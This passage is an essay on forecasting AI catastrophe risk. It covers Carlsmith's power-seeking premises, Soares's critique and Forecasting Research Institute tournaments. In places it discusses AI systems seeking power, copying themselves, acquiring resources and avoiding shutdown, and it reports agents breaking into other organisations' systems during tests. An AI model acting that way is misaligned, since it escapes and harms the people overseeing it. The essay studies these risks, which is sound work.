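A very low estimate is as confident a claim as a very high one, though people often treat it as the cautious choice. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance, as the sceptical forecasters did, expects to be wrong about only one such claim in 833, while someone who says 98% expects to be wrong about one in fifty. A low estimate can still be justified. We can be confident that a particular lottery ticket will lose because we know how many tickets there are. A sceptic about AI needs some comparable reason, and the record of past disasters can't easily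 provide one. Suppose Alice gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance, Bob gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The evidence then favours Bob by a factor of only about 2.5.

### The homework argument

Yudkowsky recommended money-pump exercises to Ngo as "homework". He said that if someone set him such homework, he would see at once how it would change his mind, and would change it immediately to save time. He thought most people insist on learning the hard way and are then surprised, for example when a breakthrough makes AI no longer seem a hundred years away.

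The principle behind this is sound. If Bob is certain that a report he hasn't opened will raise his estimate to 80%, he should already be at 80%. But he is rarely that certain. Suppose he thinks the exercises have a one-in-four chance of moving him to 80% and a three-in-four chance of leaving him at 10%. His current estimate should then be about 28%. He would go straight to 80% only if he already trusted Yudkowsky about what the exercises would teach him.

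An obvious objection is that anyone with a pet theory, such as a Marxist or a psychoanalyst, could also set a long reading list and say that critics haven't finished it. Yudkowsky expected this objection, and complained to Ngo that people hear him as they would hear someone who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world. He thinks that blaming capitalism in this way doesn't lead anyone to expect one thing over another, whereas a real generalisation gives correct answers about new cases.

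Yudkowsky compared his critics to students the physicist Richard Feynman taught in Brazil, who could recite the rule for when reflected light is polarised but didn't realise that it applied to the sea outside the window. People can certainly know a theory's words without being able to use it. But Feynman's students could check the rule by looking at the water through a polarising filter. Yudkowsky's exercises end with an agent losing money on paper, and someone could do all of them correctly and still doubt that an AGI will resemble that agent.

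Agreement among people who have studied a theory closely is also weak evidence for it, since those who find it unconvincing tend to give up early. But the critics' reply is just as general as the accusation, because it can be made against a correct theory too. In 1860, a biologist could fairly have said that opponents of natural selection needed more practice with it, and they could have answered that any crank would say so. An outsider who knows only that the two sides have accused each other in this way has learned almost nothing about which is right.

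### Six premises

Researchers can make their confidence easier to examine by splitting a claim into steps and giving a probability for each. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

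| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
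| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He would have added one or two percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He was right to ask readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", because the result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

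Multiplying probabilities often gives a lower result than people expect. If someone is 90% sure of each of six premises, multiplying gives only a 53% probability for a conclusion that needs all six. To be 98% sure of that conclusion, they must be about 99.7% sure of each premise on average. A pessimist can avoid this requirement by arguing that catastrophe needs fewer steps or can happen in many ways.

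### The multiple-stage fallacy

*Multiple-stage fallacy* is Yudkowsky's name for dividing a claim into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities until the claim looks absurd. The standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. An even chance at each stage gives him less than a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

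The multiplication is correct if each probability takes account of success in the earlier stages, but people find this hard to do. Suppose there was a one-in-four chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and that otherwise he had a 35% chance at each. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%. But surviving it is evidence that he is strong, so his chance at the second rises to about 64%, and by the sixth it is about 94%. His chance of surviving all six is about 19%, more than ten times the result of multiplying six 50% chances.

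Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that Carlsmith had made this mistake. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall estimate drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares argued that if the first few stages someone predicted do happen, that person was probably right about something important, so the later stages should become much more likely.

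Carlsmith had foreseen part of this objection. In an appendix, he shortened the argument to three premises and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admitted, because he had grown used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. It did allow Soares to give his own probabilities for the same steps:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
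|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, which is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | 17 |

The number of stages can't explain this gap, because both men used the same three. Soares then tried the six-stage version and got 69%, after guessing that it would come out lower. The extra stages cut his odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 1.5, but his odds and Carlsmith's differ by a factor of about 70. Soares chose his numbers quickly and was watching for the fallacy, so it may affect other people more. Even so, most of this dispute seems to be about AI and society, as Soares thought.

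The table also shows where they disagree most. Soares thought few failures would be bad enough to cost a trillion dollars but not bad enough to kill everyone, so people would rarely get a useful warning. He expected them not to learn from any warning they did get, as he thought they had not learned from the coronavirus. Carlsmith answered that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had greatly changed how people used nuclear power. But he sympathised with the point about narrowly avoided disasters, which is the kind of correlation that the fallacy makes people miss, and was considering raising the probability of his fifth premise to reflect it.

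### The opposite error

People can make a claim look almost certain by listing many ways for it to come true. If Alice thinks of six independent routes to disaster and gives each an even chance, the probability of at least one happening is 63/64, or over 98%. Lower probabilities can also combine into a high total, as they did for Bob's ten ways for things to go well. Twenty independent routes at 10% each give 88%. Reasoning this way is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Pessimists who say that disaster can happen in countless ways are vulnerable to it, because their routes, like Bob's, may all fail for the same reason.

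Soares used this arithmetic to reject another of Carlsmith's checks. Carlsmith had rewritten his argument as a case for survival, in which people are safe if any one of the premises fails, because people tend to think it more virtuous to give low probabilities, whatever the claim. Soares pointed out that this is the same calculation. He thought a real test would list the conditions for survival and multiply their probabilities. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares used these figures to illustrate the method, and they were not his own estimates.

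Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that people need all three conditions to survive. If they were certain to survive with all three and had a 20% chance without the full set, their overall chance would be 38%. He also argued that some claims do have many parts. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires three separate events, and multiplying is the right way to estimate its probability. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. A factor that makes several stages likely together should become a premise itself. He suggested several such factors, including a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

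A person can estimate the chance of catastrophe from the conditions it requires, do the same for survival, and check whether the two estimates add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the lists of conditions is misleading. This seems the best answer to the dispute, since it works against arguments that pad either list.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which changed. Raising either of the two 40% premises to 80% would double the total. The revision is in the direction Soares recommended, but it is well within the uncertainty range Carlsmith had already given.

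### Signs an outsider can check

Someone who can't judge the arguments can still look at how each side behaves. One sign of justified confidence is being able to restate an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts. Soares did only moderately well at this. He guessed that Carlsmith might be hoping for a handful of insights that would make alignment easy, but Carlsmith replied that this was not a big part of his view. Carlsmith said he gave some weight to optimistic answers on many questions where Soares was over 90% sure of the pessimistic one, and that these small differences added up. Soares did acknowledge that he was guessing and that Carlsmith's way of thinking seemed foreign to him.

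In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated various risks to humanity and predicted each other's answers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This seems to favour the sceptics, but people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could predict them well without understanding their reasoning.

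It is hard to predict even one's own colleagues' views. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts predicted their group's median answer to a question about the timing of digital minds. Their average prediction was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. It would be unfair to call someone ignorant for an error of that size about the opposing camp. Restating an argument is also a different skill from guessing a number, and neither skill shows that a person's own view is correct.

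A second sign is saying in advance what would change one's mind. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. That is a real condition, but he gave it only a 15% chance, and nobody can check it for decades. A condition is most useful when the person thinks it might well be met soon, because anyone can appear open-minded by promising to reconsider after an event they are sure will never happen. Carlsmith suggested a better test by asking what AI companies would do if they saw a system writing plans to kill people. He expected much more alarm than Soares did, so a real case would count against one of them.

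In 2021, before telling Ngo that the chance of a miracle was below 10%, Yudkowsky said that he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one. He was more open about past mistakes, telling Ngo that in 2008 he had paid too much attention to an audience that was nodding along to Hanson, and too little to how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. He added that he could plausibly be wrong about other things in similar ways. Being able to describe a past error this specifically is a good sign, though a person can learn from one error and still be overconfident about something else.

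Outsiders can also check details. Yudkowsky, arguing that humans have no universal instinct against killing, recalled that 40% of deaths among Yanomami men, in the Amazon, come from fights within the tribe. In 1988, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon put violent deaths at about 30% of deaths among adult men in the groups he studied. His figure of 44% was the share of men aged 25 or over who had taken part in a killing. Yudkowsky said he was quoting from memory, and his argument works just as well with 30%. Critics make mistakes like this too. Anyone who says that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that people would try to build planning AI has misread him, because most of the other 20% was for the possibility that simpler systems would be good enough to do the work.

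Small errors of this sort show how carefully someone checks facts, which matters when they also ask people to trust facts that nobody else can check. Such errors should count for much more when the conclusion depends on them.

### The record on AI questions

The most direct sign of justified confidence is a record of successful forecasts on related questions. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict AI's scores on tests including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI improved so fast on tests such as MATH that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what both superforecasters and AI experts had predicted. It says that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still underestimated it in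 the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

FRI's tournament gives a clearer comparison. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

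| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's 8%. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure, so his bet looks more impressive compared with their forecast than with Christiano's.

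Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general belief in progress as well as knowledge of the subject.

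Most individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is still a reason not to treat a good average score as proof of insight.

### Later forecasts

Forecasters were still underestimating AI on some questions in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

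One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but different ones, for a total of three. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the jump looks larger than it was. The experts' estimates were still far too low, but we can't tell from this result alone how much they misjudged AI in general.

By spring 2026, forecasters had raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In this version, the time horizon is the length of software task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4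 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

Superforecasters now expect a horizon of eight hours by 2028 and experts by 2030, so superforecasters have become the more aggressive group on this question. Over nine months, they also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. We would hope to see this from people whose forecasts had been too low. Soares described a similar correction in 2021. He tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress surprised him upwards about as often as downwards, and he ended up expecting a lot of progress.

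### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is only partial evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy may still matter, because 38 questions measure it only roughly and few of them were about AI.

Carlsmith's premises help explain the result. Faster progress bears most directly on his first premise, that the systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. If he became certain of it and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise only from 5% to 8%. Someone could have predicted every test score perfectly without any special insight into whether AI will seek power or how governments will react. Faster progress might also make the later premises more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but people disagree about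 how much.

Researchers disagree even when they are given the same measurements. Because they differ over what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply, METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director describes a later project in which worried and sceptical people started about 25 percentage points apart. They expected the most informative short-term question to close only about one point of that gap.

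Forecasters can extend a trend in AI test scores and find out within a year or two whether they were right. They have no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, and Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe might be too high or too low, and they can't find out which by practicing on test scores.

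The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes some closer to the main dispute. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1.

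## What happened when the two camps were made to argue?

The forecasts of AI test scores that turned out too low were part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. FRI wanted to find out who forecasts well and whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

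### The 2022 tournament

Participants estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in four stages, first alone and later in teams of both superforecasters and experts. FRI gave them incentives to forecast accurately and write arguments that would persuade the others. In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

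| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The odds experts gave for extinction were about eight times those superforecasters gave. Experts gave higher probabilities to every cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for the others. The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, and both dates were too late.

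Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird thought team discussion faded as the tournament went on.

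### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, using fewer people and much more of their time. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together on the design, to find out why they disagree or to settle the matter. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly and say in advance what evidence would change its own. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* that December.

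The 22 participants were eleven sceptics and eleven people "concerned" about AI risk. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI began its search for this group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

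An *existential catastrophe* here meant human extinction, or at least a million years with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. This is narrower than the AI takeover that Christiano gives a 20–30% chance, because an AI could take control and leave billions of people alive.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the project started, FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics later questioned specialists in AI risk from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Most of the remaining discussion took place on a forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when people became combative.

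| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 was released, just before the project began. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six gave a reason that a sceptic might have given, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

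### How far apart are 0.12% and 20%?

A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 832 to 1 against, and 20% is odds of 4 to 1 against. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 (832/4). A concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to move from 20% to 0.12%.

A medical test is about this informative if it detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for only one healthy person in 200. Researchers have no test like that for the long-term effects of AI. They could instead reach a factor of 208 by combining weaker evidence, but they would need almost eight independent observations, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not.

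At the start of the project the ratio was 333. Over the eight weeks, the gap therefore narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% on a log-odds scale. The convergence looks larger in percentage points because nearly all the movement was at the high end.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that people spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour on. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

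Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions by their *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. Let C be a yes to the crux and U an existential catastrophe from AI. The following formula reproduces the figures in the report:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new estimate q and an old estimate p:

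D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are to base 10. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

In the data and code published as the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, one example comes from a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She saw a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate would still be 3% if this happened, so the question had a value of information (VOI) of zero for her.

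Suppose she had said 10% instead. Her current 3% must be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so her estimate if the attacks don't happen is (3% − 15% × 10%)/85%, or about 1.8%. The VOI is then 0.0046. An oracle who told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.0585 for her, so the question's VOI would be about 8% of that.

The same averaging limits how much any question can be expected to change a very confident person's forecast. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. This partly explains the sceptics' low scores, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report each score as a share of the oracle's score.

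### Which questions mattered

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions, all about events by 2030. For comparison, the groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
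| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
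| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five researchers, Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda. If three of them halved their estimates, the group's median would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all. One explained that the researchers think very differently from him and don't convince him now, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds. Answering the question would therefore probably leave the groups further apart.

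Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only for a good reason, though people may instead be deferring to their friends. Using other people's judgement this way is sensible, but it means that each side has given the other's experts almost no chance to persuade it.

Several questions that people often argue about had no value for the median member of either group. One was economic growth, partly because 4% a year wouldn't be very surprising and partly because many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the risk. Another was whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

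FRI also asked how likely it was that economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference, with both groups divided. Some argued that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that it would show how powerful AI had become. Christiano and Yudkowsky worked hard to find a bet on economic growth, but even after a clear result, observers might not have known whether to become more or less worried about AI.

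### The question about replication

Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much closer each pair should expect their views to be once they knew the answer to a question, because a question that is valuable to one person doesn't necessarily bring two people together. In their example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Nearly all their disagreement is about whether the transformation will happen, so that part will disappear by 2030.

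The researchers found no question like that. The best one was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to bring them closer than any other would. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

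Even so, the median pair would close only about 5% of their gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Most of this would come from the case where AI still lacked these abilities after several more years of progress, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to just under 23%. If AI did gain the abilities, the median sceptic's odds would rise about tenfold, but they would have to rise another 25-fold to reach 20%. The median sceptic also saw only a 1% chance of AI gaining them.

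Some effects were larger than the median. For one pair, a sceptic who saw a 1% chance of a yes and a concerned participant who saw 55%, the answer would remove an expected 23% of the disagreement. But some concerned participants didn't know whether a yes should raise or lower their forecast, because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner but also that evaluators were good enough to catch it. The 5% also applies to one question at a time. FRI didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so nobody knows how much of the gap all 33 answers could close.

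The question was still open in autumn 2026, and no evaluator appears to have announced a conclusion that meets all three conditions. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An agent that can do this can probably obtain computing resources that nobody gave it. Running copies of itself while people try to shut them down would be harder, and a company's report of an incident isn't a formal finding about what its models can do. Still, 1% now looks too low for an event that has four more years to happen.

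The answer may depend heavily on how the question is worded. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that frontier models run on specialised hardware, so one of the detailed criteria would be much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. An AI might then be dangerous well before the answer was officially yes. James, a sceptic in the study, had the opposite worry. He thought a model might have all three abilities "only barely", and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

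Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft, suggested that the two camps' estimates may also have differed because they were answering different questions. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that technically counts. Careful definitions reduce this problem, but people had only ten minutes for most of the questions.

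### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the participants hadn't engaged enough, weren't well enough qualified or didn't understand the other side. The participants spent far longer on AI than most people in the tournament could have, and FRI had chosen the concerned group for their knowledge of the subject. When asked at the end for the best arguments on each side, both groups mostly gave the ones their opponents would have given. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

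The concerned participants argued that humanity will survive only if many things go right, but the sceptics' account of the concerned position left this argument out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed the omission, and the full report confirms it. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had argued over whether to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for disaster or those of the conditions for survival. The sceptics may have heard the argument and thought it weak, but they seem to have missed something that mattered a great deal to the other side.

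Some participants also complained that their opponents misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The study was a better test of whether ignorance explained the sceptics' views than of whether it explained the concerned group's. The sceptics had extra reading and expert guests, and they worked more than twice as many hours. The report doesn't describe any equivalent sceptical reading for the concerned group. The study is therefore good evidence that teaching a committed sceptic the standard arguments for AI risk won't make them a pessimist, but weaker evidence about what would happen if pessimists spent 80 hours studying the case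 against.

Choosing people with extreme views also limits the results. Someone who has kept a low estimate through one persuasion tournament is probably harder to persuade than a typical forecaster. The concerned participants came largely through the funder's contacts and the effective altruism community, where many people already worry about AI. With eleven people on each side, choosing one or two people differently could also have changed the medians. FRI kept the group small to get more of each person's time, which addressed the complaint about shallow engagement but made the sample less representative.

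Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often change their views only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers questioned said someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theories, but some said they had learned when each side's theory holds. But they often had new experimental results to discuss, while FRI's participants were arguing about events that hadn't happened yet.

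### Agreement over a thousand years

Another explanation was that the groups expect different things in the next few years. The short-term questions' low scores count against this, though better questions may exist. Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for a difference over the longer term. The groups gave almost the same probability that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Their answers were also much closer when FRI asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods.

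| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of those outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The wider set of bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that.

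The two groups agree in the last row, but their estimates cover different fears. For this century, they disagreed most about whether AI itself would cause extinction. The concerned group put the chance of AI doing so intentionally at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance to people making life much worse by misusing AI, twice the concerned group's figure. Two people who both say "about a third" may therefore want to prevent different things.

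The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' date was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen. FRI asked the sceptics why they expected such a long delay after AI had overtaken people at most mental work. Some said a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others pointed to robotics, since handling objects is often harder for machines than solving problems that people consider difficult. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people will develop powerful AI this century but not use it widely, for instance because it costs too much.

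Many sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One said he considered a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. On what to do now, these participants may agree more with the other group than with people who call the risk imaginary.

### Do they see the world differently?

The remaining explanation is a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned camp started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large animals. That camp also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems do something dangerous. This explanation fits the two camps' answers on the replication question, but the evidence for it is mainly what people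 wrote and said during the project, which is harder to measure than a forecast.

Readers of the summary disagreed about what the difference means. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that the difference may have nothing to do with temperament. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while someone who expects a break has to explain why, usually in several steps.

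The first reader accepted this but thought the concerned group had a problem, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The group had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records, and he took that as an extremely strong sign that its argument was not good enough to be an exception. He also thought the group had more reason to be biased, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

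His case is weaker than it looked in 2024, because the superforecasters in the tournament turned out to have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Their general record is still a reason to take their doubts seriously, but it doesn't prove them right. FRI has proposed testing whether people who trust many-step arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether these people forecast more or less accurately than others. If they trust such arguments everywhere and forecast badly, the sceptics would have good evidence for their distrust.

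## What kinds of engagement are productive?

The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued for eight weeks and finished almost as far apart as they had started, so they failed if their aim was agreement. But people also argue to find out exactly where they differ, which is worth knowing even if nobody changes their mind. They may also want to help onlookers, such as a student choosing a career or an official drafting a law, or to find mistakes in their own research. A method that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

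### Moderated dialogue

A moderator can notice things that two people miss while arguing. Soares did this for Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021, though he was hardly neutral, since he shares most of Yudkowsky's views.

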